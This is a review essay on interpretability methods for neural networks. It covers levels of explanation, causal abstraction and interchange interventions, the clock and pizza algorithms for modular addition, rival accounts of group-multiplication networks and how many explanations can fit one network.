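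*Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2009) describes the same three jobs in research on the internal clocks that give animals a daily rhythm. Looking down, researchers working on fruit flies found a gene called *period* and the protein it codes for. Looking around, they found that the protein, after a delay, shuts off its own gene, so that its level rises and falls about once a day. Looking up, they found that daylight resets the cycle. Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer discovered the gene in 1971 by searching for mutant flies whose daily rhythms were too short, too long or missing. They needed to observe behaviour to find the gene, but watching flies could not have revealed the feedback loop.

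One published reply, *Comments on William Bechtel's “Looking down, around, and up”* (2009), adds that a mechanism's organisation may depend so closely on its surroundings that researchers have to study both at once. *“Looking Up” and “Looking Down”* objects that a single explanation can't cover both a thing's parts and its context, because each requires a different type of explanation. Bechtel's advice still holds despite this objection. A biologist may well need separate answers to why a fly's clock takes about a day to complete a cycle and why it is running two hours late this week, but answering either question makes the other easier to answer.

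### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams and colleagues apply Bechtel's advice to neural networks. Interpretability researchers often contrast their work with studying behaviour, because many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues call this contrast "at best, misleading". Researchers need to study behaviour to decide what to explain, and they can also use it to narrow down the possible mechanisms.

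Williams and colleagues ask researchers to map the odd cases, look for patterns in how performance breaks down, and test for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, such as Sternberg's response times, as well as recording a model's benchmark scores. They also ask researchers to divide up a network in a way that suits their goal, because the best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

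Their most detailed example is research on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might give accurate reports because it knows a lot about language models in general. Long and several interpretability researchers then used a stricter test by checking whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs could. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic later altered models' internal states and asked the models about them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued that Lindsey's results show that a model can notice that something has changed, but not that it has direct access to what the change was.

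The description of the ability became more precise at each stage, and the experiments improved with it. Task analysis alone would have produced the first distinction, between a model's knowledge of itself and its knowledge of language models in general. Reasoning alone could also have produced the last distinction, but that distinction had little practical use until researchers could put a state into a model and ask the model about it.

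### Factual recall at four levels

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives more specific instructions. It adds a level for basic operations between Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels, and shows what a researcher studying how a language model recalls facts would write down at each of the four levels.

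At the computational level, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model has to fill in the missing attribute in a triple such as (France, capital, ?). One candidate algorithm gives each attribute separate scores for its association with France, with "capital" and with the two together, then picks the attribute with the highest total. Wine might score highly for France and Rome for "capital", but Paris would score highly for both.

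The next level lists the basic operations the algorithm needs. Vilas and colleagues suggest a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern such as "France" and a paired "value" adds associated information. At the implementation level, both MLP blocks and attention layers can work as key-value memories, so a researcher would look for the operation in both.

Vilas and colleagues want each level to constrain the others. Researchers can use the algorithm to work out what to look for in the MLP blocks, and the architecture limits which descriptions of the task can be right. There are well-defined problems that transformers can't solve, so a description that has a model solving one of them must be wrong. When researchers change their account at one level, they should check that it still fits the others.

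In work on factual recall, researchers located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that a fact's location did not indicate where to intervene to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had given the layers the wrong role because nobody had spelled out the steps the model takes from prompt to answer. They report a similar history in neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits people need for processing speech, but they understood what the parts of those circuits did much better after they proposed the steps that processing speech requires.

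Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Before trusting a method, a researcher should ask how likely it is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. They recommend trying methods on systems whose design is already known, and comparing a trained model's results with the predictions for an untrained one. A proposed mechanism should also account for different kinds of failure. A model may fail to name a capital because it never learned the fact or because of how the prompt was worded, and these failures presumably have different causes.

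In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues make a similar proposal, but they accept that a single study may not be able to cover every level and want researchers to say which level their claim concerns. They use deception as an example. A researcher could ask what counts as lying when a model does it, how the model combines what is true with an aim to mislead, or which attention heads are responsible. They think most research has addressed the last kind of question and neglected the first.

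### The level of explanation as a hypothesis

Vilas and colleagues tell researchers what to specify at each level, but researchers must still decide whether to describe the network in terms of neurons, features, circuits or whole populations. Hu and colleagues argue that this choice is a hypothesis, which the evidence may overturn. They object that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method happened to give good results.

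Recordings from the prefrontal cortex show why this is risky. Some neurons there respond selectively to one aspect of a task, but when researchers excluded them from the analysis, they could still read the same information from the rest of the population. Studying only the selective neurons would have missed this. Single neurons are sometimes the right level, though, since researchers have also found individual units in image networks that represent recognisable things and change the network's behaviour when altered. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who finds a selective neuron test whether the population still carries the information without it, and that anyone who finds a pattern across a population test whether a few neurons are enough.

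Their other principles concern what researchers may conclude once they have chosen a level. One is that ablation can mislead, in brains as well as networks. When experimenters briefly silence a region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted immediately. When they destroy the same region, the singing eventually recovers. Brief silencing evidently disturbs other regions that the song depends on. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation a part performs, and then to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

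A list of parts and their jobs doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in an area on each side of its motor cortex predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have revealed.

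Under the last principle, researchers return to the first step and ask whether they chose the right level. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm stays much the same during training while the attention heads that carry it out change. An explanation that named particular heads would soon be out of date, but a description of the algorithm would still hold.

Hu and colleagues don't require researchers to follow the principles in order or to apply all of them in one study. Their advice is therefore easy to accept, but it gives little guidance to a laboratory that can run only two more experiments. Their position is also closer to Krakauer's than it first appears, because they too want researchers to specify the behaviour precisely before deciding what kind of organisation would explain it. They differ from Krakauer mainly in how much they expect to revise later.

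### Causal abstraction

Researchers who agree with this advice can still disagree about whether a given algorithm describes a given network, and causal abstraction provides a way to test this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into three stages: proposing an algorithm, guessing where the network stores the algorithm's variables, and checking the guess by intervening on the network.

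Suppose a network has learned to add three digits, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then add the third, which can be written as an algorithm with one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

output = S + c

This is the high-level algorithm. It has to specify both the right answer and what would happen if someone set S to a different value. A second algorithm could add b and c first and always give the same totals, but it would have no variable equal to a + b.

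The second ingredient is a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activity. Under the simplest map, a particular group of neurons, L, holds the value of S. The map can leave out most of the network's connections, so a simple algorithm can describe a network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

The third ingredient is the interchange intervention, which is a form of patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The researcher then runs it on the base input again, but replaces the activity in L with the activity that the source input produced there. The same change in the algorithm replaces S = 1 + 2 = 3 with S = 4 + 5 = 9, while c is still 3:

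9 + 3 = 12

If L holds S, the network should also answer 12. That total is wrong for both inputs, so the network can't get it by computing the total correctly for either one.

One correct prediction isn't enough, however. Suppose that L actually holds b + c. The swap would then put 5 + 6 = 11 in L, the network would add a = 1, and the answer would again be 12. A different source input, (4, 5, 7), separates the two possibilities:

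| What the network uses L for | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the algorithm and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check for a small network. If the algorithm and the network always agree, and the same holds for the place where the network stores c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, which might find c in L even if the network adds c from somewhere else.

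### The accuracy score

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report how often the two agree, a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of interventions with matching answers ÷ number of interventions tested

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

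A network can do a task perfectly without fully matching the algorithm proposed to explain it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer for all four combinations. These make 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 interventions to test. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them, a score of 81.25%. Further training on the interventions raised the score to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers, so behavioural testing could not have told the two versions apart.

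Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder problem, deciding how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their candidate algorithm came from natural logic, a theory of how people might reason with ordinary sentences. It compares matching phrases, such as the grammatical objects of the two sentences, and combines the results. A model based on BERT got 88% of the answers right on new sentences, and the interventions showed that it partly followed the algorithm. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of following it. The BERT result is more informative because a model could have reached 88% without following the algorithm, whereas a model that gets most answers wrong could hardly be following an algorithm that gets them right.

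### Variables spread across many neurons

The simple kind of map often fails because trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating the activations before making the swap. If h is the list of activations in a layer, the rotated version is

z = Rh

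where R is a matrix that rotates the space without stretching it. The researcher assigns some entries of z to the variable S, replaces them with the entries from the source run to get z′, and rotates back:

h′ = Rᵀz′

The network then continues its computation from h′. The researcher doesn't know the right rotation in advance, so a training procedure adjusts R until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher measures accuracy on examples that weren't used to fit R. This method is called distributed alignment search.

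One of its first successes was with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation is the same in both, so two matching diamonds go with two matching faces, and a mismatched pair goes with another mismatched pair. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two checks in a small network that had learned the task, but they found both checks after rotating the network's activation space.

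Training the map makes the method more powerful, but it also fits the map to the hypothesis under test. A rotation can't compute much on its own, but a more flexible map might perform some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task.

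The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and every layer must have some possible activation that leads to each output. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must do the task correctly. Each input then produces distinct activations, so, roughly speaking, the map can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and pass on an activation that makes the network give that answer. With such a map, a network that adds b and c first would pass the test for S = a + b.

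Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, because an existence proof doesn't show that anyone would find one in practice. They used the Pythia family of language models and the indirect-object task, in which the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the correct name, here "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. If they copied its value from a sentence in which the first person was the giver, the model should answer "Kristi".

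Models with random weights scored 100% with a flexible non-linear map, even though they had learned nothing and two of the sizes tested, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, couldn't do the task even after full training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps. The map must have been doing much of the computation itself. The severe tests of Vilas and colleagues should catch this result, since a method that finds a mechanism in an untrained model can't be used to tell when the mechanism is absent.

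Linear maps, including rotations, did much better on this test. Their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they can't justify the impression formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned a little of the task too. Some small networks also store information in ways that no linear map can separate. Researchers may therefore miss real mechanisms if they allow only linear maps, even though they will find whatever they look for if they allow any map.

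### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if running a program only requires some mapping between a system's states and the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. On that definition, Searle said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. David Chalmers developed the usual reply, that the system's parts must also cause one another to change in the way the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Sutter's theorem is harder to answer this way because interchange interventions already test for causes.

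Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some acceptable map makes the two respond alike to interventions, and they are willing to accept very complicated maps. Such a map at least lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that a network can implement an algorithm that is not a good explanation of what the network does.

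On their account, a good explanation helps people predict what the network will do in cases they haven't examined, or after more training. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should be able to compare pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, that algorithm was a poor description of what the child had learned, even if it fitted every earlier trial.

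Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with different names. If the map had found a real variable for who was giving something, it should have worked for any names. They agree that generalisation should be important in deciding whether an explanation is genuine.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply is less convincing where they say that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning these artificial maps. That was true for one algorithm in the task with pairs, which simply stored the first object and where even non-linear maps scored around 50%. But for the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the maps reached 100% in untrained models. Sutter and colleagues measured those scores on sentences they had kept out of the maps' training data, so testing on ordinary held-out data isn't enough. A researcher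 has to test the map on examples that differ from its training data in some way that matters.

There is some evidence that simpler maps pass such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price fell between two numbers, and an altered version gave the price in Turkish lira. They also report that nobody has yet found a non-linearly stored variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most researchers have searched with linear maps, which would have missed such a variable.

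### What the task description supplies

In all of these experiments, the researchers drew the candidate algorithm from their understanding of the task. They took S = a + b from the way people add, and the phrase-by-phrase comparison from a theory of logic. An interchange intervention can then rule out the candidate. If the network answers 13 when the source is (4, 5, 7), L does not hold a + b, even if it seems natural to add the first two numbers first. This is the tie-breaking role that Krakauer gives to neural data.

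A low score does not conclusively rule out an algorithm, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or used too simple a map. In the task with pairs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of the network than in the first two, which suggested that the separate checks were no longer there, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps. Several algorithms may also fit the same network, so a high score does not prove that the network uses a particular one, even when the map is simple.

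Researchers need the task description again when they decide what counts as a fair new example. Sutter and colleagues could treat new names as a test of the same ability because they described the task as identifying the person who receives something. If they had described it as choosing between names on a fixed list, failure on new names would not have counted against the map. Defining the generalisation that Geiger, Harding and Icard rely on therefore requires a prior view of what the network is supposed to be doing, not just its activations, and surprising failures may show that this view was wrong.

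Interchange interventions can't reveal an algorithm that nobody has thought of, such as the use of rotations in Nanda's modular addition network. But a researcher who discovers such an algorithm by studying the weights can write it down with the rotation angles as its variables, then test it by swapping those angles between runs. The same kind of test works for an algorithm derived by analyzing the task.

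## Whether one task can be done by different mechanisms

Barn owls and gerbils find the direction of a sound by different algorithms, but they are distant relatives with very different brains. Animals of the same species can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. A well-studied example is the small circuit of neurons that drives certain stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes how three kinds of neuron in this circuit fire bursts one after another in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm.

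To find out how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of it for *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). Each version had three model neurons and up to seven connections, with different electrical properties for the neurons and different connection strengths. About 450,000 versions, roughly 2%, produced a rhythm with timing like that of real animals. Some of these had almost identical rhythms but very different settings.

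Requiring a normal rhythm thus eliminated 98% of the candidates but left hundreds of thousands. The survivors all had the same three neurons, so one could reasonably call them one mechanism with different settings. But a physiologist can't learn from a normal rhythm how strongly one neuron inhibits another. Stricter timing requirements don't help much either. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes one set of simulated circuits in which the neurons started and stopped firing in the same order in every circuit, yet seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

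In a keynote abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018), Marder reported that real animals also vary, by two- to sixfold, in many of the properties that matter to the circuit. All the crabs coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but under extreme changes their rhythms crashed, which revealed the differences between the animals. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, gentler interference can also be informative, because injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift the timing of their bursts in ways that reveal the strengths of individual connections.

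### The clock and the pizza

Artificial networks allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can write down the formulas that two networks use. In modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues studied, numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1, so if p is 12, then 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for a network to do this. In both, the network first turns each number a into a point on a circle, at an angle of w × a. With 12 numbers in their usual order around the circle, w is 30 degrees.

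The clock solution adds the two angles, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. To add angles, the network has to multiply, because

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Transformers can use attention for this multiplication.

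The pizza solution takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 2, this lies close to the rim of the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre, so the midpoints for 0 and 3 and for 5 and 10 are on that line too. Each answer has its own line, and the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. This method needs absolute values rather than multiplication, and ordinary ReLU units can compute those easily. The score is

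pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 and 2, but 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7, which is 8, from 2 + 8, which is 10.

| Numbers added | Right answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it | Pizza lead over the nearest wrong answer |
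|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The clock's lead is 0.13 in every row. With p = 12, accuracy alone would distinguish the pizza from the clock, because the pizza fails on opposite pairs. But Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, and no two of 59 evenly spaced points on a circle are exactly opposite. So both formulas, if calculated exactly, always give the right answer the highest score. The scores would still differ, because the pizza's lead shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, while the clock's stays the same.

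Zhong and colleagues found this difference in trained networks. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers the same weight. Both learned the task, so recording only right and wrong answers would not have revealed the difference. The right answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network and much less in the ordinary transformer. When the researchers isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

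### Why networks use several circles

One circle works in principle when p is 59, but the margins are tiny. Suppose the numbers are in order around the circle, so that w is about 6.1 degrees. The numbers 0 and 29 are then almost opposite, and the pizza algorithm's extra factor is only 0.03. The right answer's score is less than 0.0002 above the next highest, so a little noise could change the result. If w is twice as large, the numbers go around the circle twice, and 0 and 29 are almost at the same point. The factor is then 0.999 and the margin is about 0.006, nearly forty times as large.

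Each value of w is a frequency, and networks add up the scores from several. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. Three of the six were companions to the three main circles, arranged so that numbers nearly opposite on a main circle were close together on its companion.

Using several frequencies also helps clocks, even though opposite pairs cause them no problems. On any one circle, the right answer's neighbours score nearly as well as it does. Those neighbours are in different places on other circles, so when the network adds the scores, the right answer gets the maximum score from every circle and the wrong answers' scores partly cancel out.

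McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > 2[ln n − ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Four frequencies are enough to give an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1) when n is 59, and eight are enough when n is 5,900. The number grows with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly this growth in trained networks.

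A network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers uses all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 when n is 59. A network with a second hidden layer or a learned representation usually uses only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### One algorithm or two

Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one solution to the other by changing how much the networks' attention varied with the input. Networks tended towards the pizza solution when attention was nearly constant and towards the clock solution when it was ordinary. In wider networks, attention had to vary more before they switched to the clock, presumably because their ReLU layers could do more. Some networks seemed to combine the two solutions. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in the clean circles that both solutions require, and Zhong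 and colleagues left the other arrangements for later work.

McCracken and colleagues think the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 0 when divided by 4.

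A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a limited set of answers, those that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. On this account, a network learns neurons with a few different frequencies. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them.

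To test this, they replaced neurons in trained networks with simple sine waves. First-layer neurons in both clocks and pizzas fitted the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are constants. Networks trained with a wide range of settings stayed accurate after the replacement. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. When n was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that divided it exactly, as the theorem suggests.

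Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and denied that clocks occur naturally at all. They downloaded Zhong's trained models and looked at all the first-layer neurons for one frequency together. In the supposed clock, as in the pizza, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a doughnut shape. They argue that this belongs to the same family, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc.

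They make a good case that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference inside the first layer, but their claim that the two designs are nearly the same throughout is less convincing. They themselves found statistically significant differences between networks with fixed and ordinary attention on every measure. The gap was large on Zhong's measure of whether small changes to a and to b affect the scores in the same way, although some individual networks overlapped.

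The unification also doesn't eliminate multiple realizability. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They describe clocks and pizzas as sharing an algorithm but carrying it out differently, whereas Zhong and colleagues describe them as different algorithms. A researcher who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs the finer description.

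Even when researchers agree that two networks use the same algorithm, the networks can differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. With standard training, the equivalent of about 154 neurons took part in the calculation. When every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the equivalent of about 254 did. Both kinds of network used the same frequency-based calculation, and their accuracy on new sums was 99.8% and 97.6%, respectively.

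As with the crabs, the differences showed under stress. The networks that spread the computation across many neurons were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons they had barely used for addition.

### The dispute over multiplying permutations

The clock and the pizza belong to different networks, but in another case two groups of researchers trained networks in the same way on the same task and came to different conclusions about how they worked. The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always amounts to one of those 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group and the combining operation multiplication. Addition modulo p is another example.

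Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, the score for a possible answer c is

score = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When c is right, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

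A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. The scores in Chughtai's main network matched the predictions for two of them, which together explained 84.8% of the variation. Removing everything else from the scores did not worsen the network's performance. But networks that started from different random weights used different sets. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method, which they called weak universality, but not specific circuits, which would be strong universality.

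Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed instead that most neurons sorted permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5.

On this account, a neuron adds two numbers, one for the first permutation's coset and one for the second's. The numbers cancel if the combined permutation moves, say, object 1 to position 5, so the network can rule that move out if they don't cancel. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and knowing which ones apply is enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

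Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, since the numbers no longer cancelled, while flipping both left it at 100%. They also replaced ReLU, which discards negative values, with the absolute value. This should help a network that only needs to check whether a sum is zero, and the networks' average error did fall, from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. There would be no reason to expect this improvement if the networks were multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai's evidence was equally consistent with the networks using cosets, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

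Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how they worked together. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified shuffle a small set of arrows among themselves. For permutations of four objects, these can be the four arrows from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. A neuron that measures where one arrow ends up fits Chughtai's matrices and also gives the same value throughout a coset. A full circuit has neurons for every pair of arrows.

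Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives a network's accuracy, but a good explanation should let a program guarantee a level of accuracy with less work. Using their own explanation, the program ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. The coset explanation produced no guarantee for any of the networks.

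Wu's explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of these lacked some of the required pairs of arrows or combined them inconsistently, even though their individual neurons fitted both earlier descriptions. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They accept that failing to get a guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault could lie in the choices made when turning an informal account into a proof.

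They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew couldn't work the way the coset account required, and the results went in the same direction as before. The success of those interventions therefore did little to confirm the coset account, although their failure could have refuted it.

Knowing the task can narrow the options, though it doesn't settle the dispute. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the symmetries of the multiplication table to calculate, before training, which part of the input space a network would come to rely on. For permutations of five objects, two candidate regions tied, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. Ordinary training took a median of 64,050 steps before the network did well on new pairs. Confining the network to one of these regions from the start reduced this to 150. This is an impressive success for task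 analysis, but a network could use the same 16 dimensions for matrices, cosets or arrows.

### Many explanations of one network

The crab and modular addition examples show that different systems can do the same thing in different ways. A separate problem is that several explanations can fit a single system. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations.

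They distinguished two strategies for finding an explanation. In the "where-then-what" strategy, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its parts. In the "what-then-where" strategy, which underlies causal abstraction, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

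Using the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. For the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

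Some of these explanations are not serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible even if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network may contain two copies of it. They also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so the full network may not use some of the circuits that work on their own, as in Drori's experiments.

The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because those tests changed activity inside the working network. Sutter's theorem relies on very complicated maps between algorithm and network, but simple maps were enough here. The task may partly explain the matches, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail.

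### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues don't insist on a single explanation. People who want to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do it. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for people who want a single explanation, perhaps to feel that they understand the network. Choosing the simplest candidate wasn't enough in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. They would rather researchers accounted for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, or tested the explanation in several ways, as Vilas and colleagues recommend. They also acknowledge that finding a single explanation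 may be impossible.

In practice, the choice between rival explanations matters if they predict different results for something a person might do. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics never do. But if one explanation of a network places a variable in two particular neurons and another places it elsewhere, they may predict different results when someone deletes those neurons or continues training. A developer who plans to do either has a reason to find out which explanation is right, and can do so by trying the change on a copy of the network.

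## Whether harder tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms

XOR and modular addition are very simple tasks, which may be why networks can do them in so many ways. There may be far fewer ways to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. If so, researchers could learn a lot about a system's mechanism by studying the demanding task it performs, before looking inside the system, and multiple realizability would be less of a problem for brains than for toy networks.

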